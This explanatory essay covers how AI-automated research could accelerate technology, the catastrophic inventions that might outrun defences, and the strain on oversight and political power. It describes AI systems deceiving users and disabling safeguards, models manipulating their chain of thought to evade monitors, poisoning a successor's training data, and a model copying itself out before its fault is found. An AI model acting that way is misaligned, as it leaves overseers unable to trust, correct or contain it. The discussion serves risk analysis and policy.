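The 2026 shortage of memory chips is an example of demand growing faster than factories can increase production. AI data centres need enormous amounts of memory, and chip makers have not kept up. A reader who commented on *The AI Industrial Explosion* called memory a good indicator of what a "speed crunch" looks like.

Chip makers can earn a great deal by expanding, but a memory factory takes years to build and adjust until most of its chips work. They may also hesitate because earlier booms ended in gluts. Something similar happens on a much larger scale in the early years of Binder's model, when investors outbid everyone else for machinery and building workers, and the prices of physical goods rise. The shortage is therefore compatible with an industrial explosion, but is evidence that the first doubling would be slow.

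A sceptic might say that such shortages would recur at every step, because a missing part can stop a whole factory. Binder replies that buyers wait several years for turbines and transformers because of queues, not because each one takes that long to make. That is a good answer for an economy that already has enough turbine factories, but the queues would be longest in the first few years. Although his model of those years limits each industry to its existing capacity, it divides the economy into only 71 sectors, too few to reveal a shortage of one specialised machine. When a reader suggested that advanced chips would be the real bottleneck, Binder answered in the comments on *The AI Industrial Explosion* that chips make up only a small part of the equipment needed, but conceded that grouping them into a larger sector might hide the problem.

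Construction time is probably not a major obstacle. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, though most factories take one to two years. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that even an average delay of two years between paying for a building and using it would lengthen the doubling time to only about 17 months, before allowing for consumption and resource costs. Binder thinks robot crews working day and night could finish most buildings in three to six months.

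Permits could cause longer delays, and Binder's fastest estimates leave them out. He accepts that regulation would slow construction but doubts that it would prevent construction everywhere, because any state or country that allowed robot factories would become much richer than its neighbours. Permits are thus more likely to affect where growth happens than whether it does. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that this would favour authoritarian governments, which can ignore environmental rules and force their populations to save more. A country that allowed robot factories would still need to obtain the AI, chips and machine tools, and a few countries control most of the supply.

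### How chips and power would speed up AI research

More chips would let AI companies run more AI researchers and more experiments. Better AI would earn more money, which would pay for more chips. This hardware loop is already running with human help. 80,000 Hours reports that leading AI companies have been increasing their computing power three- to fourfold a year and their revenue four- to fivefold.

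The hardware loop could sustain progress even if the software loop failed. In the earlier example with λ at 0.4 and β at 0.6, AI doing all the research on a fixed stock of chips improved ever more slowly. If the stock of chips doubled every year, the same equation implies that software efficiency would settle into quadrupling every year. Progress would then accelerate only if the stock of chips began to grow at a faster rate.

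The hardware loop is slower because each round involves physical work. A better chip needs a production line, and more chips need new factories and power stations. According to Davidson and Hadshar, AI algorithms double in efficiency every year or less, while the computing power that a dollar buys doubles about every two years. They also expect that going from the first good robot to millions of them would take years.

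The software loop could therefore produce most of its acceleration before industry had changed much. In the projection by Chan and colleagues, AI progress becomes ten times faster after about 17 months, when a chip factory begun on the first day might still be under construction. The first dangerous inventions from such an acceleration would have to be ones that existing factories and laboratories can make.

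## Dangerous inventions that arrive before their defences

A destructive invention could cause a catastrophe before robot factories exist. A single laboratory could start a pandemic by releasing an engineered virus, because the virus would multiply by itself. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2019), is the best-known account of how an invention could ruin the civilisation that makes it.

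### Bostrom's urn

Bostrom compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial. Some, such as nuclear weapons, have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People cannot put a ball back, because they cannot un-invent a technology. Bostrom thinks we owe the absence of a black ball so far more to luck than to careful policy.

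Nick Bostrom asks what would have happened if nuclear weapons had been easy to make. After the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, a bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Suppose a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass had been enough. A government could have banned nuclear physics, but students would have guessed why, and scientists abroad would have discovered the method themselves. It could have confiscated glass and batteries, but probably only after several cities had been destroyed.

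Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain abilities that make devastation extremely likely unless civilisation leaves its current "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop every individual or small group from doing something terrible, the world has no reliable way to solve global problems that need cooperation, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, now more than 1.2 billion people, or a fall of over half in world output that lasts more than a decade.

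Bostrom describes four kinds of vulnerability:

| Bostrom's example | What the technology does | Who causes the damage |
|---|---|---|
| Easy nukes | Lets small groups cause mass destruction | The few who want to |
| Safe first strike | Rewards whoever attacks first | Powerful states with ordinary motives |
| Worse global warming | Makes a slightly harmful act worthwhile for many people | Millions of people, each a little |
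| Surprising strangelets | Carries a hidden risk of disaster | Nobody on purpose |

The danger from easily made weapons depends on how easy they are to make and how much harm each one does. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. But if the same effort produced a pathogen that could kill billions, Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably last only a few years. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million, or over 8,000 people worldwide, could not be deterred from mass destruction.

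Some inventions could be dangerous because they would let a country strike first without fear of retaliation. By the mid-1960s the United States and the Soviet Union each had weapons that could survive an attack and retaliate, many of them on submarines, so neither could gain by striking first. A technology that made submarines easy to track could have removed that protection. A physics experiment could also cause a catastrophe by accident if it created strangelets, a hypothetical kind of matter that might convert the whole Earth into more of itself. Physicists consider the chance negligible, but calculations can be wrong. In 1954 American scientists expected the Castle Bravo bomb to yield 6 megatons, but it yielded 15.

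Bostrom estimates that halving the number of dangerous people would cut the risk from easy weapons by only 5 to 10 per cent. Nobody knows whether a future weapon would let one person kill a million people or everyone, so devastation could take anywhere from one attacker to thousands. Halving the number of dangerous people would prevent it in only a small part of that range. The only general protection he finds against easy weapons is intensive surveillance, which he illustrates with a camera collar for everyone on Earth. At about $140 per person a year, this would cost less than 1 per cent of world output. He acknowledges that the dangers of such a system would have to be weighed, but says almost nothing about them.

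Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The historical record is not enough to settle it. If people have made 1,000 major inventions without ruin, the usual statistical rule shows only that the risk per invention was probably below 0.3 per cent. The true risk may be higher, because people can only make this estimate if no earlier invention has wiped them out.

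### Why useful knowledge is also dangerous

In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2024) argues that researchers cannot pursue only beneficial inventions, because a deep understanding of nature gives people more power to do both good and harm. Von Neumann made the same point in 1955, writing that it is never possible to "separate the lions from the lambs".

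Nielsen worries that research will eventually find "recipes for ruin", cheap and simple instructions that a small group with an ordinary education could follow to do catastrophic damage. Nobody knows of one today, and the idea may seem absurd. The atomic bomb also seemed absurd to people who lacked the relevant physics, because it involves bringing together two lumps of inert material, each small enough for one person to carry. Admiral William Leahy, who knew a lot about explosives, said the bomb would never go off.

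On this view, an AI system that always obeys its users would still be dangerous, because its users could include a doomsday cult. Nielsen says he would probably leave the general problem of dangerous technology to later generations if superintelligent AI were not likely to make it arise sooner.

Nielsen does not prove in detail that such recipes exist, and he thinks people's views depend partly on their training. Physicists and chemists have seen how much power ordinary matter can hold, while economists tend to be sceptical. A sceptic can reasonably ask for a specific example. Nielsen replies that any example people can describe today does not take superhuman intelligence to discover, and that publishing a convincing one might help someone use it. This explains why the evidence is thin but does not strengthen it.

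The same knowledge also helps defenders. Whether a dangerous discovery is ruinous depends on what defences exist when someone makes it, such as immunity to a germ. Bostrom therefore recommends "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones so that the protection comes first. This can help even if people eventually invent every possible technology.

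### The inventions people fear most

**Engineered pathogens** are germs that someone has altered to spread more easily, kill more often or evade immunity. Nielsen notes that many people consider them the most imminent danger. Pandemics already occur naturally, and researchers once accidentally made mousepox, a mouse virus, far deadlier. In the 1990s the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to make biological weapons but lacked the skill, some of which AI might now supply. *The New Bioweapons* (Brent, McKelvey and Matheny, 2024) warns that synthetic biology could destabilise the world.

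Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) reports that researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, are studying how AI agents could reduce the expertise an attacker needs. The lead author of RAND's biosecurity plan thinks the most dangerous thresholds are still ahead, and wants to limit access to the biological data most open to misuse while keeping it available to legitimate scientists. Bostrom suggests having a few closely monitored companies make all synthetic DNA.

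If prevention fails, a defence has to detect the outbreak early and protect people until there is a treatment. *Physical Approaches to Civilian Biodefense* (Patel, Milton and colleagues, 2025) examines physical protection for civilians. Good masks and air filters work against airborne germs that nobody has identified yet, and governments can stockpile them.

Accidents are also a danger, and an escaped germ could be harder to contain than a lost bomb because it can spread. In 1966, according to a Hoover Institution paper, the American military accidentally dropped four hydrogen bombs in Spain. The navy raised the last one from the sea about 80 days later.

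Many molecules in living things can exist in left- and right-handed forms, like gloves, and life on Earth consistently uses one form of each. Mirror bacteria would use the opposite forms. Nobody has made any. In December 2024, Katarzyna Adamala and 37 other scientists warned in the journal *Science* that immune systems might fail to recognise mirror bacteria, and that most viruses and predators that limit ordinary bacteria could not attack them. As a result, mirror bacteria might infect people, animals and plants across the world.

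The group judged that making mirror bacteria was at least a decade away and would need large investments. Faster research could shorten that, although much of it would be laboratory work, where AI saves less time. Drugs might protect some patients, but nobody could treat all the world's wild plants and animals. The group recommended not making the bacteria, which is the best defence. This is easier than giving up most other dangerous technologies, because mirror bacteria have few uses that people would miss.

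**Drone swarms.** *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists drone swarms among the new dangers of rapid technological progress. A swarm is many small armed aircraft that find their targets and coordinate with little or no human control. It is probably the least speculative invention in this section, because armies already use armed drones in enormous numbers and mainly need better software and cheaper production. Jamming radio signals would not stop a drone that has no human operator. A city that shot down 99 per cent of 10,000 drones would still suffer 100 hits, so defenders need interceptors that cost no more than the drones.

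**Far larger nuclear arsenals.** Expanding a nuclear arsenal requires no new discovery. The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in 1986, according to Bostrom, and has roughly 12,000 today. If a country built 100 warheads in one year and doubled its production every year, it would have added 12,700 by the end of the seventh year. An automated economy might make that affordable. The extra warheads would make a war more destructive but not necessarily more likely. A country has less reason to strike first if the other side's weapons would survive, and more reason if its own arsenal is large enough to destroy them. No existing shield could stop thousands of missiles, so the main defences are treaties, inspections and forces that can survive an attack.

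**Atomically precise manufacturing** means building objects by placing atoms or molecules exactly where a design requires them. Living cells do something similar when they make proteins, so some version is possible. A general-purpose factory that works this way is much more doubtful. The chemist Richard Smalley argued in 2003 that chemistry would not allow it, and in 2006 the US National Research Council concluded that nobody could reliably predict what such systems would achieve.

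The popular fear is "grey goo", tiny machines that copy themselves out of control. Nielsen takes this seriously because life has twice transformed the planet by reproducing, once when it began and again when microbes added oxygen to the air. A less exotic danger is that such factories could make weapons quickly and cheaply from common materials. The defence would be to control the factories and what they can produce, and these controls would have to begin before the factories were widespread.

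### What speed adds

Suppose the next 100 major inventions each carry a 0.1 per cent chance of ruin when someone first tries them. The chance that at least one ends in ruin is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5 per cent. This total risk is the same whether the inventions take a century or a decade, but the risk each year is ten times as high if they take a decade.

Speed can matter if an invention stays dangerous until someone builds a defence. Suppose each one carries a 0.1 per cent chance of ruin for every year without a defence, and that the defence, once built, works perfectly. In the slow century, one invention arrives each year and its defence takes a year. The result for the fast decade depends on how quickly defences arrive:

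| How defences arrive | Risk over a slow century | Risk if the inventions arrive in a decade |
|---|---|---|
| Each takes one year, however many are in progress | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| Each takes a tenth as long in the fast decade | 9.5% | 1% |
| Defenders can finish only one a year | 9.5% | 99% |

Faster invention therefore raises total risk if defenders fall further and further behind, but a delay before each defence is not enough by itself. In the last row, the defence against the hundredth invention arrives about 90 years after the invention. The 99 per cent figure is far too high as a forecast, because real defenders would deal with the worst threats first and find ways to work faster. But the comparison shows that the relative speed of attack and defence can matter more than the speed of invention.

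The offence-defence balance is how easy it is to cause harm with a technology compared with preventing that harm. In biology, it seems to favour offence. Chan and colleagues, drawing on a 2025 RAND study, point out that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines. But a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to one person after another. *Asymmetries in Biosecurity*, a summary of the RAND study, reports that four of the five asymmetries the study identified favour the attacker.

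An article in War on the Rocks (2026) argues that mRNA, the technology behind some COVID-19 vaccines, can produce new defences in days. Its author co-founded a company that develops RNA medicines, but the claim is fair as far as design is concerned, since Moderna designed its vaccine within days of the publication of the virus's genome in January 2020. The first large Western approvals came in December, so even instant design would save little of the time that vaccination takes. The virus had reached more than 100 countries by mid-March. If infections doubled every three days without slowing, one case would become more than eight billion in 100 days, although real outbreaks slow as people become immune or avoid one another.

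Computer security may be more favourable to defenders. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) presents a model in which growing investment by both sides helps the attacker at first and the defender later. In a program with 100 flaws, for example, the attacker can use only those that the defender has missed. If each side independently has a 10 per cent chance of finding any given flaw, the attacker will have about nine usable flaws. At 50 per cent the number rises to about 25, and at 99 per cent it falls to about one.

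AI could make software safer once it finds almost every flaw, after a dangerous period in which it finds only some. But this requires defenders to be able to fix the flaws they find. Programmers can release a fix within hours, though some owners will not install it for years. Nobody can update the human immune system this way, so in biology, more research by both attackers and defenders may never come to favour the defenders.

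Defences can also increase the risk of war between rival powers. Suppose one country is a year away from a shield that would stop every nuclear missile. Its rival will soon be unable to retaliate and may decide to attack while it still can. If the shield took 20 years to build, the rival could develop weapons that evade it or negotiate a treaty. A sudden acceleration would leave much less time for either. *You don't understand the offense-defense balance pt 1* argues on similar grounds that people worried about catastrophe put too much faith in defensive technologies and too little in political institutions. That objection applies much more to missile shields than to air filters, because air filters don't threaten anyone.

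### The case for going faster

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that faster technological progress usually makes humanity more likely to survive in the long run. Leopold Aschenbrenner is an investor who once worked at OpenAI. Their argument starts from dangers that continue for as long as a technology exists, such as the possibility of nuclear war. If h(A) is the yearly risk of catastrophe when technology is at level A, then:

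total risk = ∫ h(A) dt = ∫ h(A) / (dA/dt) dA

The second form adds up the risk from each level of technology. A level's contribution is its yearly risk multiplied by the number of years people spend there, so moving through it twice as fast halves the contribution. A level with a yearly risk of 0.2 per cent carries a total risk of about 9.5 per cent if it lasts 50 years, and about 1 per cent if it lasts five.

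Stopping would not be safe either. If progress ended permanently and the yearly risk stayed at 0.1 per cent, the chance of catastrophe would be 63 per cent over 1,000 years and would approach certainty after that. Long-run survival is possible only if the yearly risk eventually falls towards zero quickly enough. If it never does, catastrophe is inevitable at any speed of progress, so moving faster does not reduce the chance of long-run survival.

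Trammell and Aschenbrenner expect the risk to fall because richer people can afford more safety. A second car matters less to a family than the first, and staying alive matters more as life gets better. In their model, a society accepts growing danger while it is poor, then gives up more and more consumption to reduce that danger as it gets richer. They call this rise and fall in risk an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after a similar pattern that economists have proposed for pollution. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) agrees that standard economic models predict this turn towards safety, and finds those models consistent with the data.

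The benefit of speed can be modest even when every assumption holds. In the paper's main simulation, the yearly risk is now about 0.1 per cent and starts to fall in about 25 years. Humanity has a 65 per cent chance of surviving indefinitely, and jumping ten years ahead raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

When the danger comes from the act of inventing, the total risk depends on how yearly risk changes with the speed of progress. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that yearly risk varies with speed raised to a power, ζ (zeta). If safety policy does not change, the total risk then varies with speed to the power ζ − 1. If ζ is 1, speed makes no difference to the total risk, as with the 100 inventions tried once each. A tenfold acceleration would raise the total risk from those inventions from 9.5 to about 27 per cent if ζ is 1.5, and lower it to about 3 per cent if ζ is 0.5.

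ζ could be above 1 if new technologies are more dangerous in combination, or if too many arrive for anyone to check. It could be below 1 if one precaution covers several dangers, as when a city tests its sewage for every known germ. A later version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), concludes that the safest rate of technological growth is typically positive and may be high.

### Where that case fails

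The argument assumes that progress speeds up evenly, including progress in safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner themselves give an example in which safety improves at a fixed pace, however fast technology grows. Yearly risk in this example is proportional to the level of technology divided by the square of time. Humanity has some chance of surviving forever if technology grows with the square root of time, but no chance if it grows faster than in direct proportion to time.

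An AI-driven acceleration would probably speed up design and calculation more than clinical trials, construction or vaccination, and many defences depend on the slower work. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's result is therefore a weak reason to welcome this acceleration, though it is a good reason not to stop all technology for ever.

They also assume that policy is optimal by the standards of the people choosing it. A government that ignored the danger, or whose decisions took effect too late, could reverse the result. *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an online discussion of an early draft, objects that rivals may build dangerous technologies however rich they are. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) adds that the shift towards safety could fail if countries cannot coordinate, or if powerful AI systems acquire fixed values before people recognise the danger.

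In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Charles Jones (2023) asks how much danger people should accept to become richer. He imagines a society choosing how long to use AI that raises consumption by 10 per cent a year but carries a yearly risk of human extinction. A year of life for an average American is worth about $250,000, or six times average yearly consumption. In his model, people should keep using the AI until this ratio equals the growth rate divided by the yearly risk. If the risk is 1 per cent, they should stop when a year of life is worth ten times yearly consumption.

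How soon that happens depends on γ (gamma), which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer:

| γ | Years of use at 1% yearly risk | Rise in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57-fold | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27-fold | 2% |

With a 2 per cent yearly risk, society should not use the AI at all in any of these cases. When γ is 2 or more, even infinite wealth would not justify a large gamble, because there is a limit to how much consumption can improve a life. The main exception is AI that helps people live much longer. Jones finds that this could make large risks acceptable, because longer lives can compensate for a risk of death in a way that more possessions cannot.

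Jones says the risk figures are "completely made up", and his results are very sensitive to them. In his model, stopping is perfectly safe, whereas in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's, stopping for ever is fatal. Neither model fits a world that already has nuclear weapons and might pause one technology for a few years. In Jones's simple model, every benefit and danger arrives at once, so it cannot be used to test whether a slower pace would give people time to make AI safer.

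*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models that possibility for the risk of humans permanently losing control of AI. The scenario begins when AI can do all software engineering and assumes a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe if developers then work at full speed for 18 months. If safety research achieves nothing, spreading the same progress over 30 months raises the risk by 5.4 percentage points, because people are exposed to dangerous systems for longer.

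The developer could instead spend the first year of those 30 months entirely on safety, then take 18 months to reach the same level of AI. It would keep using spare computing power for safety, and customers would get nothing until the end. This plan cuts the risk to 8 per cent or less if safety research works at least 69 per cent as well as the scenario assumes. Gan took the scenario's figures from forecasters' judgements, and nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes.

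## Decisions, oversight and political power under time pressure

A sudden acceleration would still carry some danger even with good defences against new weapons, because somebody would have to decide when and how to use those defences. Governments might have to settle questions before they understood them. Control over the most capable AI might also pass to a few people, or to the AI itself, while everyone else was still working out what had happened.

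### The compressed century

MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the years from 1925 to 2025 compressed into one decade, with decisions sped up as well as inventions. In their scenario, the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, starts in October 1926, and a bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Second World War lasts about seven months. Governments then set up the United Nations, the World Bank, NATO and the forerunner of the European Union in less than eight months. The world comes close to nuclear war more than once a year on average.

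If events had moved ten times faster, the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 would have lasted 31 hours instead of 13 days. President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Vasily Arkhipov, an officer on a Soviet submarine whose captain wrongly believed that war had begun, would have had less than an hour to talk the captain out of firing a nuclear torpedo. In the real crisis, many of Kennedy's advisers at first favoured an air strike, and he had several days to settle on a naval blockade instead. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision made within 24 hours would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

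Taken literally, the exercise makes everything run ten times as fast, including thought, so the same events would follow in the same order and nobody would notice. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore add a reverse version, in which every invention arrives on its usual date but people are awake for only 1 hour and 40 minutes a day, a tenth of a normal waking day. They have less time to understand each development and are under more pressure to act quickly, so a serious mistake becomes more likely.

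The danger depends on how fast technology changes compared with how fast people can think and agree. At ten times the usual pace, a four-year presidential term would contain forty years' worth of new technology. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature 23 years after Hiroshima. If diplomats still needed 23 years to reach a similar agreement, they would finish after 230 years' worth of technological change.

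The analogy is misleading in other ways too. A crisis does not get shorter just because inventions arrive faster. The Cuban missile crisis lasted 13 days partly because ships needed days to cross the Atlantic and leaders needed days to decide. New technology can also give people more time. Washington took nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, and a better link would have left more of the day for thinking. Sleepers lose time for everything equally, but a government can drop less urgent business and put more staff on a problem, although the president's own time is still limited.

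Most inventions need no urgent decision. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to greet another tree. Treebeard's slowness did no harm until an army came to cut down his forest. In a fast decade, slow institutions would probably manage well enough for long stretches, but not during the few weeks when decisions are urgent.

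### Catastrophe through chaos

What might happen in those weeks is the subject of an essay by Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Catastrophe through Chaos*, describes a disaster with no single cause and no obvious villain:

1. AI becomes able to replace a top researcher at an AI company. About a year later, companies have between 10,000 and a million automated researchers.
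2. These systems are useful and mostly well behaved. They sometimes deceive their users or try to switch off their safeguards, but no single failure does enough harm to outweigh the benefits, so developers keep going.
3. At least three developers are within six months of one another. Improvements leak between them, and each knows how much it would gain by reaching superintelligence first.
4. Governments have no law or plan that matches the danger. Armed forces help to protect the companies without controlling them, and nobody is sure who would be in charge in an emergency.
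5. AI goes from human level to superintelligence in six months to three years. Several dangers become serious at the same time: a war between rival powers, an engineered pandemic, a seizure of power by one company or country, and AI that nobody controls.
6. One of these happens and nobody can reverse it. Everyone involved explains their own part by pointing to somebody else.

Hobbhahn thinks this is the typical way AI would cause a catastrophe, but he does not consider it the most likely future, and he thinks AI could also turn out very well. He finds the scenario frustrating because it gives no clear priority. If, for example, five independent dangers each had a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one did would be 23 per cent. Removing one danger entirely would lower the total only to 19 per cent.

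In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), writes that OpenAI directs its research towards AI that improves itself because he believes this is the only way to stay at the frontier. But he says he is not claiming that greatly speeding up such research is right for the research community as a whole.

Hobbhahn's third step also looks accurate. In *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, StanislavKrym (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Hobbhahn was less accurate about restraint. He thought it extremely unlikely that any company would pause voluntarily, but OpenAI and Anthropic both briefly delayed training in the autumn of 2026.

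The scenario is hard to test because almost any disaster would fit it. It also depends on the length of the transition. If superintelligence arrived overnight, people would have no time to make a series of bad decisions, and if it took twenty years, ordinary politics might adapt. But a slow transition could still cause turmoil. A reader who commented on *Catastrophe through Chaos* imagined AI that only doubles the speed of AI research while cheap robots put people out of work. In this example, one country bans automation, and its industries then lose their markets to countries that allow it.

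### How people lose sight of the research

Engineers who write a training program learn how it works and may notice when something looks wrong. If AI writes the program, they read a summary instead, and after years of this they may no longer be able to judge the program. Chan and colleagues expect people to lose both the chance to find problems and the expertise to recognise them.

Some of this has begun at OpenAI. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that several teams have stopped holding the office hours in which staff helped researchers with technical problems, because agents now do much of that work. This saves time, but experienced staff presumably also heard about odd results in those conversations. People still had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours. They step in because the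 agents still need help, so this oversight will disappear as agents improve, without anyone deciding to remove it.

The volume of work makes oversight harder. Suppose a team can read 20 changes to its software a day. If AI makes 2,000 a day, the team can read only 1 per cent of them. That sample would still reveal common faults, since one that affects 1 change in 50 would turn up every two or three days. But a single harmful change would have a 99 per cent chance of going unread.

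AI companies therefore rely on other AI systems to monitor their models, often by reading the "chain of thought", the written reasoning that a model produces as it works. OpenAI avoids rewarding or punishing this reasoning in training, so that the model has no direct incentive to hide anything in it. Pachocki says this monitoring is becoming less reliable for three reasons. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, and the company does have to reward or punish those messages in training. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing it out.

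An undetected fault could spread to later models. An AI system with harmful goals might pass them on if it prepared the training data for its successor. Chan and colleagues call this poisoning the successor. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that developers can normally correct a bad model after release. But a model that behaved well until it had enough power could have copied itself elsewhere before anyone discovered the fault.

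Oversight could still work. An AI reviewer could read all 2,000 changes, and Pachocki reports that GPT-6 Astra is significantly better aligned than the model before it, meaning its behaviour is closer to what people intend. He also hopes to train monitors that directly examine the activity inside a model. But nobody has solved the problem of how to trust the reviewer, especially if it is a copy of the model under review and has the same blind spots. Pachocki expects progress in AI to depend more and more on developers' confidence in their monitoring, but a lack of confidence will slow a company down only if it is willing to wait.

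### How a lead of months could become decisive

Companies and countries have often been a few months ahead of their rivals without gaining power over them. A lead of the same length would be worth much more if progress were accelerating. In the projection by Chan and colleagues, fully automated AI research becomes ten times faster after about 17 months. Suppose a rival has the same number of chips and follows exactly the same path three months later:

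| Months since the leader automated its research | Leader's advantage in software efficiency if progress is steady | Leader's advantage if progress accelerates as projected |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.6 times | 1.6 times |
| 10 | 1.6 times | 2.1 times |
| 14 | 1.6 times | 3.4 times |
| 17 | 1.6 times | 12 times |

The rival never falls more than three months behind, yet by the end the leader can run 12 times as many AI researchers on the same hardware. This result depends on r, the returns to research effort, staying well above 1. If r were below 1, the leader's advantage would shrink.

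A state might use such an advantage to break into an enemy's computer networks or design weapons the enemy could not match. The enemy could foresee this and attack first. A company could turn a temporary lead into a lasting one by buying up chips, minerals and sites for power stations before others understood their value. MacAskill and Moorhouse also imagine such a company filing more patents than anyone has before, covering parts of the high seas with solar farms and using its influence to shape the rules.

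A country's courts, parliament and newspapers can restrain powerful people partly because nobody can foresee and evade everything these institutions do. A group with secret access to a far better AI system might be able to, and could also use the system to persuade key officials. Someone who helped to build an automated army could plant hidden instructions that made the army obey that person instead of the government. Pachocki worries about projects that once needed thousands of experts and will soon need only a few people with a large computer.

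A regime that took power this way could keep it for a long time. Human supporters change their minds, but the regime could copy the values of its AI supporters unchanged for as long as it liked. It could also use AI surveillance to find its opponents. Such surveillance is hard to reject outright because it might also help a democracy discover a plot or a bioterrorist.

Better software would not by itself give its owner political control. An alarmed government could cut off the electricity to a company's data centres. A country with nuclear missiles on submarines can deter an opponent that has better AI, as long as the submarines stay hidden. And 17 months is too short to build an industrial base for a new army. The earliest dangers are therefore likely to be cyberattacks, persuasion and the capture of existing systems, all of which a government might fail to notice in time.

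### Advisers, defenders and rivals

AI could also help people keep up. A president with 20 minutes to answer an ultimatum could have an AI adviser read every intelligence report and compare the likely results of each reply. MacAskill and Moorhouse think such advisers might help significantly, but human brains and institutional timetables would still limit the pace. Leaders who accept a recommendation they have no time to check have in effect let the AI decide.

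Some decisions also have to be made before trustworthy advisers exist. MacAskill and Moorhouse think agreements to share power after very advanced AI arrives are feasible only if people work on them beforehand. A country has much more reason to promise the loser a share of power before it knows whether it will win the race than after it has won. AI might help enforce such an agreement, since two rivals could build their automated armies to obey it. The agreement could then last even if both rivals came to regret it.

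Another reply is that AI would also speed up safety research and defence. Pachocki considers this the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly. Kahn finds it circular because it offers more powerful AI as the remedy for powerful AI. It is not entirely circular, since a model that people can still supervise might help to secure power grids before a more dangerous one appears, and several past advances in safety came from general progress in AI. But the argument only supports building models fast enough to defend against those that others are about to build. It also gives every developer the same reason to hurry, and it fails if the defenders cannot control their own model.

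The spread of technology to rivals may be the best protection against one group taking power. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate from May 2026 that freely available models were about four months behind the best private ones. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, an essay by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, says that competition helps to prevent a concentration of power. But this protection weakens as progress accelerates, because the same delay becomes a larger disadvantage. On the same projection as before, a rival four months behind would face a 20-fold disadvantage after 17 months. Faster spread would also give dangerous abilities to more people, including people who want to build weapons.

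### What governments could prepare

Chan and colleagues argue that normal policymaking would be too slow once an intelligence explosion had begun, so governments must prepare beforehand and carry out their plans as evidence comes in. Their three priorities are finding out what is happening inside AI companies, developing ways to steer and limit it, and helping society adapt. Pachocki and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, helped write the paper, so its proposals have some support inside the companies they would restrict.

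Governments first need information, because companies use their newest systems internally before anyone outside sees them, and existing reporting rules mostly don't cover this internal use. Companies could report how much of their research AI does, how quickly their algorithms are improving and who approves wider use of a new model. They could also report how they divide spending among staff, chips for experiments and chips to run AI researchers. Those figures would help settle the disputes over r and over whether a shortage of chips would stop the loop. Independent inspectors could work inside the companies, as they do in American nuclear power stations.

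To limit an intelligence explosion, a government could require a company to have good monitoring in place before it expands its automated research, or cap how far AI abilities may rise in a given period. It could arrange with data centres to pause particular kinds of work in an emergency, and require companies to run risky tests on computers with no outside connection. It could also use prizes and tax incentives to steer AI towards safety research and neglected diseases. The paper recommends that countries share reports of incidents, develop ways to check that others keep their promises, and play war games to practise for a crisis.

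To adapt, institutions would have to act faster while keeping the limits on their power. Officials could use AI in their own work and write emergency plans for mass job losses or a loss of control over AI. Laws could require government AI to obey legal limits, and journalists and citizens' groups could get timely access to AI systems good enough to detect abuses by officials. MacAskill and Moorhouse also propose spreading data centres and chip production across several democratic countries, so that no single government or company controls them all.

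Better information is the easiest of these measures to justify, because all the others depend on someone noticing the acceleration. If it never comes, companies will have spent some staff time on the reports and given up some secrecy. Measures to slow the acceleration need much more agreement, because a country that uses them alone may fall behind.

### Slowing down in 2026

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed a public letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. The letter called for an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the speed of automated AI development, according to AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reports that Anthropic endorsed the letter and Amodei signed it.

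Pachocki went further in September, writing that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling up responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until developers shared safety standards, which auditors, governments or international bodies could then enforce.

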